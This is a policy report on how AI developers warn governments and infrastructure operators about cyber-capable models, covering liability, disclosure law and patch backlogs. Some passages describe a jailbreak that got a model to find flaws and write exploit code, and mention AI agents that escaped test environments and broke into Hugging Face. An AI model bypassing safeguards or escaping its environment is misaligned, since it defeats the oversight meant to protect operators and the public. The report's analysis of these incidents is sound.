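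To get this protection, the developer must voluntarily submit the information to DHS, the only agency the Act covers, with an express statement that it expects protection. After a spoken briefing, the developer can send the statement in writing within a reasonable time. The U.S. Code's *Protection of voluntarily shared critical infrastructure information* (2024) then exempts the information from the Freedom of Information Act. If the developer submitted the information in good faith, nobody may use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the developer's written consent.

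The Act does not protect what the developer tells the utility or the NSA directly. It also does not stop a plaintiff from getting the same facts from another source.

Contracts cover some of what these laws leave out. The law firm Wiley Rein suggests that companies unsure whether the 2015 law covers their work with the Gold Eagle clearinghouse look for protection in the terms of participation. Its note, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), recommends treating the law as the first of several layers of protection.

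A confidentiality agreement for the water utility could settle:

- which engineers and suppliers may see the material
- when the secrecy ends
- what the utility must do if someone requests the documents under a public-records law
- whether anyone who receives the material may trade on it
- whether the developer promises that its findings are accurate

A confidentiality agreement binds only the people who sign it, so it cannot stop a customer from suing. It also cannot exempt a city-owned utility from its state's public-records law, or lawfully prevent an employee from reporting possible securities violations to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

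The 2015 law leaves existing contracts in place. A developer that has promised a software maker to keep a flaw secret for 90 days should not assume that the law lets it tell the maker's customers sooner.

### What a warning does to the recipient

The 2015 law protects the water utility from lawsuits over receiving an indicator and creates no duty to act on one. But other laws may create such a duty, and the warning can help prove that the utility failed to meet it.

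#### Negligence

To win a negligence case, a plaintiff must generally prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused harm as a result. A kind of harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated it. A utility that has seen a demonstration of an attack on a treatment plant will find it hard to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable.

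Judge Learned Hand's formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) shows how a warning can change what counts as reasonable. It compares the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L.

Suppose, hypothetically, that separating the utility's office computers from its plant equipment costs $150,000 a year and that a successful attack would cause $10 million in damage. If the manager reasonably estimates a 1% chance of such an attack each year, the expected annual loss is $100,000, which is less than the cost of separation, so the utility can justify waiting. If a credible briefing raises that estimate to 3%, the expected loss rises to $300,000 and the utility can no longer justify waiting. Courts weigh the same factors, though they rarely calculate them this literally.

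Foreseeability alone does not make a utility liable. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), a tenant fell on a dark staircase during New York City's 1977 blackout and sued the power company, Consolidated Edison. The state's highest court ruled that the company owed him no duty for that part of the building, because its contract there was with his landlord. The court worried about exposing a utility to claims from millions of people. A city-owned utility may also have immunity under state law. A plaintiff would still have to show that the missing precaution would have stopped the attack.

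#### Directors

Shareholders can sue directors for failing to oversee a company. In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, shareholders must show that the directors acted in bad faith, either by making no real attempt to set up a system for reporting important risks or by knowingly ignoring the warnings from one they had. The rule comes from the *Caremark* decision of 1996.

This test is difficult for shareholders to meet. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let a case proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board had no system for monitoring food safety. But in 2022 a lower court dismissed a similar suit against directors of SolarWinds, a software company that hackers had used to reach its customers. The court found that weak oversight of cybersecurity did not amount to bad faith.

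A capability briefing could be the kind of warning that directors must not knowingly ignore, but they do not have to accept every recommendation. If a board hears the warning, asks what the measures would cost and decides to wait until a planned shutdown in March, it has a good defence even if the attack comes in February. If the board never hears the warning because TLP:RED barred the security chief from passing it on, the problem is instead a failure of the board's reporting system.

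#### Telling investors

Under rules the SEC adopted in 2023, a public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. An incident is an unauthorised event on or through the company's own information systems. Learning that a model could break into those systems is not an incident, so a briefing alone does not trigger the four-day deadline.

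The company still has to describe its cyber risks in its regular reports, and shareholders can sue if it leaves out a risk it knows about. Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors in 2018 that its risks had not materially changed, although it had already found a flaw that exposed the data of users of its Google+ social network. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue over the omission.

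A company has less reason to disclose a general warning about AI, because every company faces much the same risk and investors can read about it in the news. The case for disclosure is stronger if the briefing reveals a serious flaw in a system the company depends on. The company would then need to correct any misleading statement without publishing instructions for attackers, and its confidentiality agreement should allow disclosures that the law requires.

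#### Whether this keeps firms away

These rules give lawyers a reason to advise operators against attending briefings, since an operator that doesn't attend has no notes for a plaintiff to find. The SEC's 2023 lawsuit against SolarWinds quoted employees' internal criticism of the company's security. A judge dismissed most of the claims in 2024 and the SEC dropped the rest in 2025, but a company reading the complaint could easily have concluded that candid records were dangerous. A small utility may also stay away to avoid learning of a danger it can't afford to fix.

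However, ignorance is a weak defence, because courts also ask what a careful operator would have found out. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost the barges they were towing in a storm off New Jersey. Without working radios, their crews had missed weather reports that would have led them to take shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Hand still held the owner responsible, writing that for some precautions "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

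An operator that declines a briefing to avoid knowing about a danger may still be liable for it, much as a tug owner can be liable for not carrying a radio that would have received storm warnings. An operator that was never invited has a better defence, at least until the news becomes public. After Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026, nobody who ran a large network could credibly claim not to have heard that AI could find software flaws. Attending a later briefing on Mythos would therefore have added little to an operator's legal exposure, unless the operator learned there of flaws in its own systems.

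There is little evidence that fear of liability has kept firms from attending briefings. More than 300 security chiefs joined the FBI's classified session on the bank attacks in March 2013, though that count leaves out firms that declined, and liability may have deterred some of them. Attending a briefing and then doing nothing is probably riskier than staying away. The power company that kept its factory-set passwords after the Aurora advisory would have struggled to justify that decision to a jury.

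Legislators could give operators a legal defence if they respond reasonably to a capability briefing. This would make attending less risky without excusing operators that ignore what they hear. Since 2018, an Ohio law has given companies a similar defence against certain data-breach lawsuits if they follow a recognised cybersecurity framework.

### Private warnings as market information

Someone who knows about a dangerous model before the public does may be able to profit from that knowledge. A bank's security officer could learn at a briefing that a model has found serious flaws in a listed company's software, and then bet that the company's shares will fall.

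US law prohibits trading on material nonpublic information when this breaches a duty of trust or confidence. The duty can be to the source of the information, even if the trader has no connection with the company whose shares are traded. Under an SEC rule, a person who agrees to keep information confidential takes on such a duty. The agreement should also expressly forbid trading, because a judge held in a 2009 case against the investor Mark Cuban that a promise to keep information confidential was not, by itself, a promise not to trade on it. An appeals court revived the case without settling the point.

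Prosecutors have applied insider-trading law to cybersecurity. In 2017 an executive at the credit-reporting company Equifax worked out that it had suffered a major breach, and he sold nearly $1 million of its shares before the public found out. A court sentenced him to four months in prison. Under the STOCK Act of 2012, members of Congress and their staff also have a duty not to trade on what they learn through their work. That duty would cover committee members who watch a model find flaws in a live session.

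#### Regulation FD

Regulation FD, for "fair disclosure", restricts what a listed company can say about itself in private. It applies when the company gives material non-public information mainly to brokers, investment managers and their staff, or shareholders who are likely to trade on it. The company must tell the public at the same time if the disclosure is intentional, and promptly if it is accidental, which generally means within 24 hours or before the next day's trading on the New York Stock Exchange begins, whichever is later.

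The rule became important for Anthropic when it listed its shares in November 2026. Investors might consider a large jump in a model's abilities, or a decision to delay its release for safety reasons, to be material. A briefing on either for bank executives could fall under the rule, since many large banks own brokers and investment managers. The list of restricted recipients does not include government officials, or a water utility's security manager unless the manager owns Anthropic shares and seems likely to trade.

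The rule does not apply to recipients who expressly agree to keep the information confidential. The agreement can be spoken, though a signed one is easier to prove. A TLP label on a slide may not be enough by itself, because it records the developer's request but not the recipient's agreement. A large bank that agreed would have to keep the information away from its trading desks.

Regulation FD covers information about Anthropic and its securities, so it is unlikely to apply if the company tells a bank only about a flaw in another company's product. The ban on insider trading still applies.

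A listed developer can comply by getting agreements before the meeting or by publishing the general claim at the same time. Publishing also helps operators who were not invited. If Anthropic had been a listed company on 7 April, it could have briefed the banks about Mythos in general terms that day with little risk, because it had just announced the model publicly.

### Duties to tell governments

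The warnings in this report were mostly voluntary. California, New York and the EU require some developers to report to officials, often in confidence:

| Law | What officials receive | When | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Exempt from the state's public-records law |
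| New York's RAISE Act | Reports of critical safety incidents | Within 72 hours, once the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 | State law allows agencies to withhold trade secrets, among other things |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Notice that a model has crossed a computing threshold, a report on its risks, and reports of serious incidents | Notice within two weeks; the risk report by the time the model goes on the market, with limited exceptions | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |

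#### California and New York

SB 53 applies these reporting duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They send the summaries to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which must set up a confidential way to submit them and limit access to staff who need to know.

The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also act in one of several specified ways, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. An attack on a city's water supply could meet that definition, but it might not if the model only helped a skilled criminal plan it.

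The summaries cover risks from the developer's own use of its models, such as a model escaping the developer's control. They do not have to cover what outsiders might do with a model after release. The developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model, but that is too late for operators to prepare before outsiders can use it.

A quarterly schedule is also slow for a warning. If a developer finished its assessment the day after sending a summary, Cal OES might not hear about it for three months. Senior US officials learned about Mythos at least 72 days before general release, so a quarterly summary could have arrived after the public had a similar model.

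The deadlines for incidents are shorter, at 15 days under SB 53 and 72 hours in New York. SB 53 also requires a warning within 24 hours if an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a test result showing that a model can break into a water plant is not, by itself, an incident under these laws, so the developer could know about the danger for months without a reporting deadline.

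#### The European Union

The EU rules come closer to requiring a capability briefing. A model counts as posing systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, unless the developer can show otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It then has to test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

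The code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU AI Act, lists cyberattacks among the risks that developers must assess. Signatories agree to give the Commission's AI Office a report describing the model, its risks and its safeguards. The shortest deadline for reporting an incident is two days, which applies when a model is involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the code in 2025.

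The risk report is due when a developer puts a model on the EU market. A developer that gives a model only to selected partners in the US can argue that it has not yet put the model on the EU market, so European officials may learn of the danger much later than American officials. The report also gives officials a description of the model but no access to it, and ENISA still had to negotiate with Anthropic before it could test Mythos.

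None of these laws requires the developer or the officials to warn the operators who may be attacked. Cal OES could write its own warning, as it did in its Mythos bulletin of April 2026, but it could not reveal the contents of a confidential summary. The 2002 Act would not add protection to the summary, because it covers only voluntary submissions to DHS. For a water utility in California, the most useful reform would probably be to require Cal OES to turn any urgent report into advice that operators may read and share.

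## What operators and governments do after a warning

A water utility that received clear advice from an agency such as Cal OES would still have to carry it out. If the advice is to fix a software flaw, the software's maker first has to write a patch. The utility then has to test the patch and find a time to install it, and attackers can use the flaw in the meantime.

### Waiting for a patch

AI models now find flaws much faster than people fix them. The best public figures cover open-source software. Openwall (2026), a project that runs security mailing lists, recorded Anthropic's first count in May. The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* adds a figure for the serious flaws. The security-data company VulnCheck made its own counts from Anthropic's public ledger, most recently in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with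 Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Flaws counted | Fixed | Share fixed | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | All that Mythos had found | No figure | Under 1% | Anthropic |
| 22 May | 1,596 reported to maintainers | 97 | 6% | Anthropic |
| 22 May | 530 of these, rated high or critical | 75 | 14% | Anthropic |
| 8 September | 26,153 found, whether reported or not | 202 | 0.8% | VulnCheck |
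| 2 November | 37,966 found, whether reported or not | 217 | 0.6% | VulnCheck |
| 2 November | 5,087 reported to maintainers | 629 | 12% | Anthropic |

VulnCheck's percentages are low partly because its totals include flaws that Anthropic has not reported yet. According to VulnCheck, only about a tenth had reached a maintainer in September. The ledger also marked far fewer flaws as fixed in November than Anthropic's dashboard did. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, compared VulnCheck's criticism with the dashboard and concluded that only part of the criticism is valid.

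Anthropic's figures are still discouraging. The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled between May and November, but the number of reported flaws without a patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458. Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. Progress across all software is probably better, because neither count includes the flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix quietly in their own products.

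The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in June that almost nothing had a patch and that Anthropic would not release the details behind its numbers (Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic later launched the ledger, which addresses part of his complaint.

The number of people available to write patches varies widely. More than 100 developers worked for about two months on AI-assisted repairs to the Firefox browser, which shipped fixes for 271 Mythos findings in April. By contrast, one person maintains radare2, a tool for analysing compiled programs, as a hobby. In *Myths in R2Land*, that developer, pancake (2026), describes receiving 372 reports in one email at 1 a.m. The project's policy was to fix any known vulnerability within 24 hours.

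The reports were good, and pancake found no false positives among them. But The Decoder reports that a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average. At that rate, one person fixing 372 of them in turn would need more than 14 years, though many of the fixes are presumably much quicker. Even so, several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed time to design patches. A small supplier of pump-control software could be in the same position, with utilities waiting for each fix.

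Maintainers also spend time on poor reports. VulnCheck counted 34 published reports about curl, and curl's maintainers had decided that 19 of them did not describe vulnerabilities.

### Testing and installing it

Attackers often exploit vulnerabilities before a patch is available. In March 2026 the security company Mandiant said that patches came out an average of seven days after exploits, according to Cybersecurity Dive. At that average, an operator that installs every patch on the day of its release is still open to attack for a week.

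Attackers use only a small minority of flaws, and Mandiant's figure presumably covers only those. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic and knew of only two that attackers had exploited. An operator that can tell which few flaws are dangerous therefore gains most by fixing those quickly.

The usual schedule for publishing flaws suits offices better than plants. Anthropic explains that, by convention, people who find a flaw publish it after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. If a water-treatment plant shuts down for maintenance once a year and the patch arrives on a random day, the chance that the next shutdown falls within 45 days is about 12%. If it doesn't, the plant has to shut down early or run with a flaw whose details are public.

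Strict deadlines do not solve this, and they do not help with industrial equipment that nobody can patch. CISA now requires federal agencies to patch critical vulnerabilities within 72 hours, but according to a commentary in SC Media, a security trade publication, the rule doesn't account for how much old technology the agencies run.

The table doesn't show how many operators installed the available patches. Software makers and maintainers can publish counts of their fixes, but a hospital or power company has little reason to announce that it is running old software. As with Aurora, the public may learn how operators responded only if a regulator asks them.

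### Doubts about Gold Eagle

The US government launched the Gold Eagle clearinghouse in July partly to speed up repairs. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), the clearinghouse mainly coordinates other people's work and does not direct companies to fix flaws.

By mid-August, several experts had told Cybersecurity Dive that they expected little from Gold Eagle. Katie Moussouris, whose company Luta Security advises organisations on handling vulnerability reports, said that the Carnegie Mellon team receiving the reports had too few analysts and that, without more money, reports could wait weeks or months. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software-security company Chainguard, expected most people to keep reporting flaws directly to the software's maker. He also thought that users of Mythos and similar models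 had already become much better at telling real flaws from false ones, one of the jobs the government gave Gold Eagle.

Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI-coding company Corridor, saw no need for Gold Eagle. He said Congress had already given CISA the job of raising awareness of vulnerabilities, so the government should rebuild that agency's staff and relationships. These critics know the field well, but some have a stake in the outcome. Chainguard, for example, runs its own project for coordinating vulnerability reports.

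In a fact sheet dated 14 August, CISA described Gold Eagle as software that can take in large numbers of AI-generated reports, check them and remove duplicates. According to Steptoe, the White House also wants the system to rank flaws so that the worst are patched first. GovCIO's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* describes faster ranking as one of the system's purposes.

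The experts saw the most promise in using Gold Eagle to raise awareness of new patches. It could also advise on which flaws to fix first, because the government knows more than a software maker about which industries foreign hackers and criminal gangs are targeting. Attackers exploit so few flaws that this advice could save operators a lot of wasted effort.

No single ranking of flaws suits every operator. Moussouris points out in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* that at least two of the four criteria in CISA's own directive on prioritising updates depend on the organisation applying them. A flaw in remote-access software might come first for a water utility whose supplier logs in from outside, but hardly matter to a plant with no outside connection. Gold Eagle could tell operators which flaws attackers are using and how to block them, and let each operator decide what to fix first. This would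 not need a new kind of system, because CISA has published a catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities since 2021.

Moussouris also advises measuring repair rates and time to patch before a programme starts, because otherwise nobody will know whether the programme helped. The Glasswing figures could provide part of that baseline, at least for open-source software.

### What financial supervisors can demand

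A bank's supervisor can ask the bank what it did about a warning and penalise it for a poor answer. The British authorities set no new requirements in their joint statement of May 2026.

The New York Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers in the state, had binding rules before Mythos was publicly known. Firms must scan their systems for vulnerabilities and fix them promptly, starting with the riskiest. They must also keep an inventory of their systems that records when vendor support for each one ends, and report many kinds of incident within 72 hours. In October 2024 the department told firms to consider AI-enabled attacks in their risk assessments, but said it was not adding requirements.

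Every April, a firm's highest-ranking executive and its security chief must also certify that the firm complied with the rules, or admit where it did not. Having to sign this gives the executive a good reason to ask whether the firm has installed its patches.

Water utilities face much less pressure. US law requires the larger ones to assess their risks, including those to their computer systems, every five years. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency tried to make states check the cybersecurity of water systems during regular inspections. Three states and two water-industry associations sued, and the agency withdrew the requirement. If a New York bank and a water utility receive the same warning about AI, the bank is therefore more likely to act on it, even if the utility is in more danger.

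### When a government keeps a flaw

Governments have more options than operators. They can defend their own networks, regulate companies, restrict a dangerous model, or use it and the flaws it finds to attack others. Using flaws to attack others conflicts with defence, because a flaw that a government keeps secret for its spies also stays unpatched in its own hospitals.

The best-known example is EternalBlue, an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The agency reportedly used it for more than five years and told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that someone had stolen the tool. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. Two months later, attackers used the stolen tool to spread the WannaCry malware, which disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Many of the trusts had not installed the patch, so the NSA's secrecy was only part of the cause.

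The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose such a flaw. The charter that the White House published in November 2017 sets out the steps:

1. An agency finds a flaw that neither the software's maker nor the public knows about. It submits the flaw to a secretariat at the NSA and recommends disclosing it or keeping it secret.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies in the process within one business day.
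3. Agencies with an interest in the flaw have five business days to agree or object. If they disagree, their experts meet within seven business days to look for a compromise.
4. The Equities Review Board, which includes the CIA and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Treasury, Energy and Commerce, makes the decision. It tries to reach consensus and otherwise votes. An agency that still objects can take the dispute to the National Security Council.
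5. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, an agency tells the maker, within seven business days where possible. If the board decides on secrecy, it reconsiders the decision every year.

The charter favours disclosing a flaw unless the government has an overriding reason to use it. But an agency's agreement with a partner can limit what the government may disclose, and flaws covered by such an agreement bypass the usual review.

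#### Flaws found by AI

The charter does not distinguish between flaws that people find and flaws that AI finds, so the NSA should submit any unknown flaw it finds with Mythos. Outsiders cannot tell whether it does, because the board's decisions are generally secret. A flaw that Anthropic has reported to the software's maker falls outside the process because the maker already knows about it.

The number of flaws would also strain the process. In 2023 the government disclosed 39 flaws through it, including ten it had kept secret in earlier years. Anthropic has been reporting about as many every two days as the government disclosed that year. A board that normally meets once a month could not discuss each one, so it would have to delegate most decisions or judge similar flaws as a group.

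A capability briefing that names no flaw falls outside the process, but it may still be valuable to an agency that carries out attacks. The NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones. If its officials learn that a model can take over a certain type of controller, they also learn that foreign power plants using that controller may be vulnerable. Australia and Britain also put their national cyber defenders inside agencies that spy on foreign communications.

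A developer can reduce this problem by reporting each flaw to the software's maker before briefing a government, or on the same day. The government can still exploit the flaw until operators install the patch, but it can no longer decide whether the maker finds out. This approach does not work when the briefing is about a general capability.

Some critics think governments should be less involved. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) argues that state-run clearinghouses and reviews would let officials see more of companies' proprietary algorithms and model weights. It argues instead for disclosure by the companies themselves, citing Glasswing as an example. Disclosure by companies would limit what spy agencies learn, but it would leave companies to decide which operators get help.

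### The directive of June 2026

Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary process for covered models. Ten days later, on 12 June, the government imposed mandatory restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. A letter from the Commerce Department to Anthropic barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using either model.

Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

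#### The stated concern

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood from officials that someone had found a way to jailbreak Fable 5, that is, to bypass the safeguards that kept ordinary users from its hacking abilities. At that point, the government had given the company only verbal evidence.

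Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the technique came from researchers at Amazon. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

Anthropic replied that other models could do the same. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tested could produce the demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If this is right, barring foreigners from Fable 5 did little to keep them from having this ability.

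The company ran these tests itself and was losing business every day, so it had reason to play down the problem. It had also said that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. An official could reasonably have seen a narrow bypass, found within days of release, as a sign that a worse one might follow. That would justify urgent testing, but it is a weaker reason to cut off every foreign user without showing the developer written evidence.

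#### The reaction

On Sunday 14 June, a group of security experts led by Stamos published an open letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders experts urge feds not to block Fable access* counted 126 signatures, including those of at least 26 current or former security chiefs. The signatories asked the government to lift the directive. They argued that:

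- the reported technique only let people review code for flaws, which defenders do every day
- models such as Mythos were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good"
- Chinese open-weight models were only months behind, so the ban hurt defenders more than attackers
- any restrictions should rest on scientific evidence and a democratic process

Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who also opposed the directive, criticised some signatories for playing down abilities that they had earlier called a threat. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, thought the letter contradicted itself. He also noted that most defenders would have no access to Mythos even if the government gave in, because Anthropic offered it only to Glasswing partners.

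Others suspected a political motive because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, could not tell whether the order was an attack on the company or extreme caution about national security.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. They asked which laws the department had relied on, whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard, whether officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem before issuing the order, and what would persuade them to withdraw it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

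#### How it ended

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The company reported that the classifier stopped the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocked ordinary programmers' harmless requests for help with code more often than before.

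Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government put pressure on Anthropic and also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

### Whether restrictions discourage warnings

A developer that expects to lose a product if it gives a warning has a reason to say less. It might wait for stronger evidence, describe the danger in vaguer terms or not tell the government. Kahn reports that Peter Girnus, a security researcher, thought Anthropic had invited the order by presenting its models as weapons, because a government would eventually believe it.

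Developers may also become more careful about their partners when the evidence comes from one of them. Amazon was a Glasswing launch partner and an investor in Anthropic, and its chief executive took his worries to the Treasury Secretary. Partners should be free to report dangers to the government, but a developer that saw the result might give fewer companies access to its next model, especially its competitors.

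Anthropic responded by publicly promising to share more. For models that clearly advance abilities relevant to national security, it offered officials longer access before release and staff to help them run tests. It also promised to notify them quickly of serious jailbreaks, show them its threat intelligence before publishing it, and take part in the clearinghouse.

These promises are weak evidence that the directive did no harm. Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and another sudden shutdown could have frightened investors away. Bove also cites a Politico report that Dario Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. A company in this position may hand over more models for testing while becoming less candid about doubtful results. Outsiders would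 struggle to detect this because they never hear about warnings that a developer withholds.

Clear rules would make it less risky to be candid. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided a law sets out a fair and transparent process. It has also proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much ability an attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work they take to use, and how easily others can find them.

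If Anthropic's tests were accurate, the Amazon technique would score low on both the ability gained and the range of attacks. Anthropic drew up this scale after the government restricted its models over that technique, so officials would need their own evaluators to check the scores. Still, a developer that knew which score would trigger a restriction could report minor problems without fearing that the whole product would be restricted.

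### The objection about democratic control

Most of these arrangements rest on private agreements between companies and officials. Voters did not choose the companies, and Congress has had little say in the rules.

*AI Governance by Phone Call*, a Lawfare article by the law professors Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), made this objection before the June order. In May the White House invited AI executives to watch President Trump sign an earlier version, then cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand. David Sacks had phoned Trump that morning and reportedly passed on industry fears that a voluntary review would turn into a licensing system.

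The draft explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, and the authors thought it about as mild as such an order could be. They accepted that it could have delayed a participating company's release by 90 days, and that a secret NSA benchmark would have helped officials favor some of the companies that wanted early access over others.

They thought having no settled process was worse. Officials would still get access to models, but through back channels and on terms that changed from case to case. In a crisis, a White House under pressure would improvise and probably go too far. The directive of 12 June, which came 17 days after the article, fits that prediction well. But by then Trump had signed a revised order that set up a formal voluntary process, with a window of up to 30 days, and this was not enough to prevent an improvised response. The article proposed that Congress make the rules.

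Lawmakers have since made similar complaints. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August some of them criticized the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy while the White House worked with companies on secret safety measures. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked the administration for federal safety standards and much broader independent testing.

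Senators wrote to the Trump administration about AI safety and security after a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Johnson (2026) reports in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* that the administration still had not published its testing agreement with AI companies.

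Outside testers cannot fully make up for this. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that his organisation had investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's invitation. METR could publish some findings, such as those about catastrophic risks, but its researchers could not discuss others because of nondisclosure agreements. OpenAI also decides which testers get access to its unreleased models. Cantwell and Rounds want government laboratories, universities and other qualified evaluators to do more of this work.

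Cairncross defended voluntary collaboration at an event on 1 October. He argued that a government that gets directly involved tends to start making adjustments itself, which is hard to reverse and would slow American innovation while China is trying to catch up. *National cyber director* (Starks, 2026) also reports his view that cooperation was improving across critical infrastructure, with pilot projects for rural hospitals and defence systems.

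His argument about speed has some merit, because Congress has struggled even to renew the 2015 information-sharing law, which most of the people involved support. But the government itself made adjustments through the June directive, without the public rules that a law would have required.

The argument is also much stronger against regulating models than against disclosing how the private arrangements work. The administration could publish its testing agreement, with the technical thresholds removed, without slowing any company. Members of Congress can also examine secret evidence in private, as the four House members who wrote to Lutnick had suggested doing in a classified meeting.

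## When secrecy helps and when it should end

Members of Congress can question officials about a secret in a closed meeting, but an uninvited operator learns nothing until the secret becomes public. The wait may protect that operator if an earlier announcement would have helped attackers more than defenders. However, the operator may also lose months it could have spent fixing a weak system.

### Swire's model

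Programmers like to say that there is "no security through obscurity", because outsiders who can see how a system works will find its weaknesses and help to fix them. Soldiers and sailors in the Second World War learned the opposite rule, that loose lips sink ships. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, tried to work out when each rule is right. Swire, a law professor, sorted disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders:

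| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain: anyone can already look it up | Open source: publish it, so that others can find and fix flaws |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military: keep it secret | Information sharing: tell defenders and try to keep attackers from hearing |

A capability briefing as a whole falls under information sharing, but any working attack code in it falls under the military rule, and routine security advice falls under the open-source one. Byrden (2004), in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, similarly replied to Swire that people who favour disclosure do not want to disclose everything.

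Swire also explains why secrecy often protects computers poorly. A hidden defence is most effective against the first attack. An army may get only one chance to cross a minefield, but hackers can attack the same firewall or program repeatedly, with little effort, and learn something each time. This argument applies less well to a dangerous AI capability, because attackers cannot discover it by probing a firewall. They have to build or obtain a comparable model, which usually takes longer.

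According to Swire, disclosure does the most good when a system has many outside users and nobody can reach only the friendly ones or order them to act. Secrecy suits an organisation that knows who its own people are and can give them orders. The 104 US nuclear plants in the Aurora case were close to such an organisation, since their regulator could call all the chief nuclear officers to a mandatory meeting. The country's tens of thousands of water systems are much closer to the case where disclosure does the most good.

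*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) warns against applying lessons from software flaws to AI. It points out that programmers can often write a patch within weeks, that the patch removes the flaw completely, and that many computers install it automatically. Other dangers have no such fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete defence was to replace the master-key system. A water plant has a similar problem if nobody can patch its controllers.

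They also argue that publication helps some attackers more than others. It gives little help to a group that could have made the discovery itself, or to one that could not use it. It most helps those in between, such as a criminal gang that can carry out an attack but could not have invented it. A developer therefore needs to consider which attackers it worries about. Keeping a method secret may stop the gang for a year but a foreign intelligence service for only a few weeks.

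### What publication does to attackers and vendors

Swire's model uses only "high" and "low" rankings, not numbers, as Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) notes. Researchers have since measured some of the effects, though only for software flaws.

#### Attackers

In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used 14 honeypots, computers that exist only to attract attacks. They recorded traffic during nine periods of about a week each between November 2002 and December 2003, then searched it for attempts to exploit 328 randomly chosen flaws. Some flaws were still secret, some were public without a patch, and the rest had patches.

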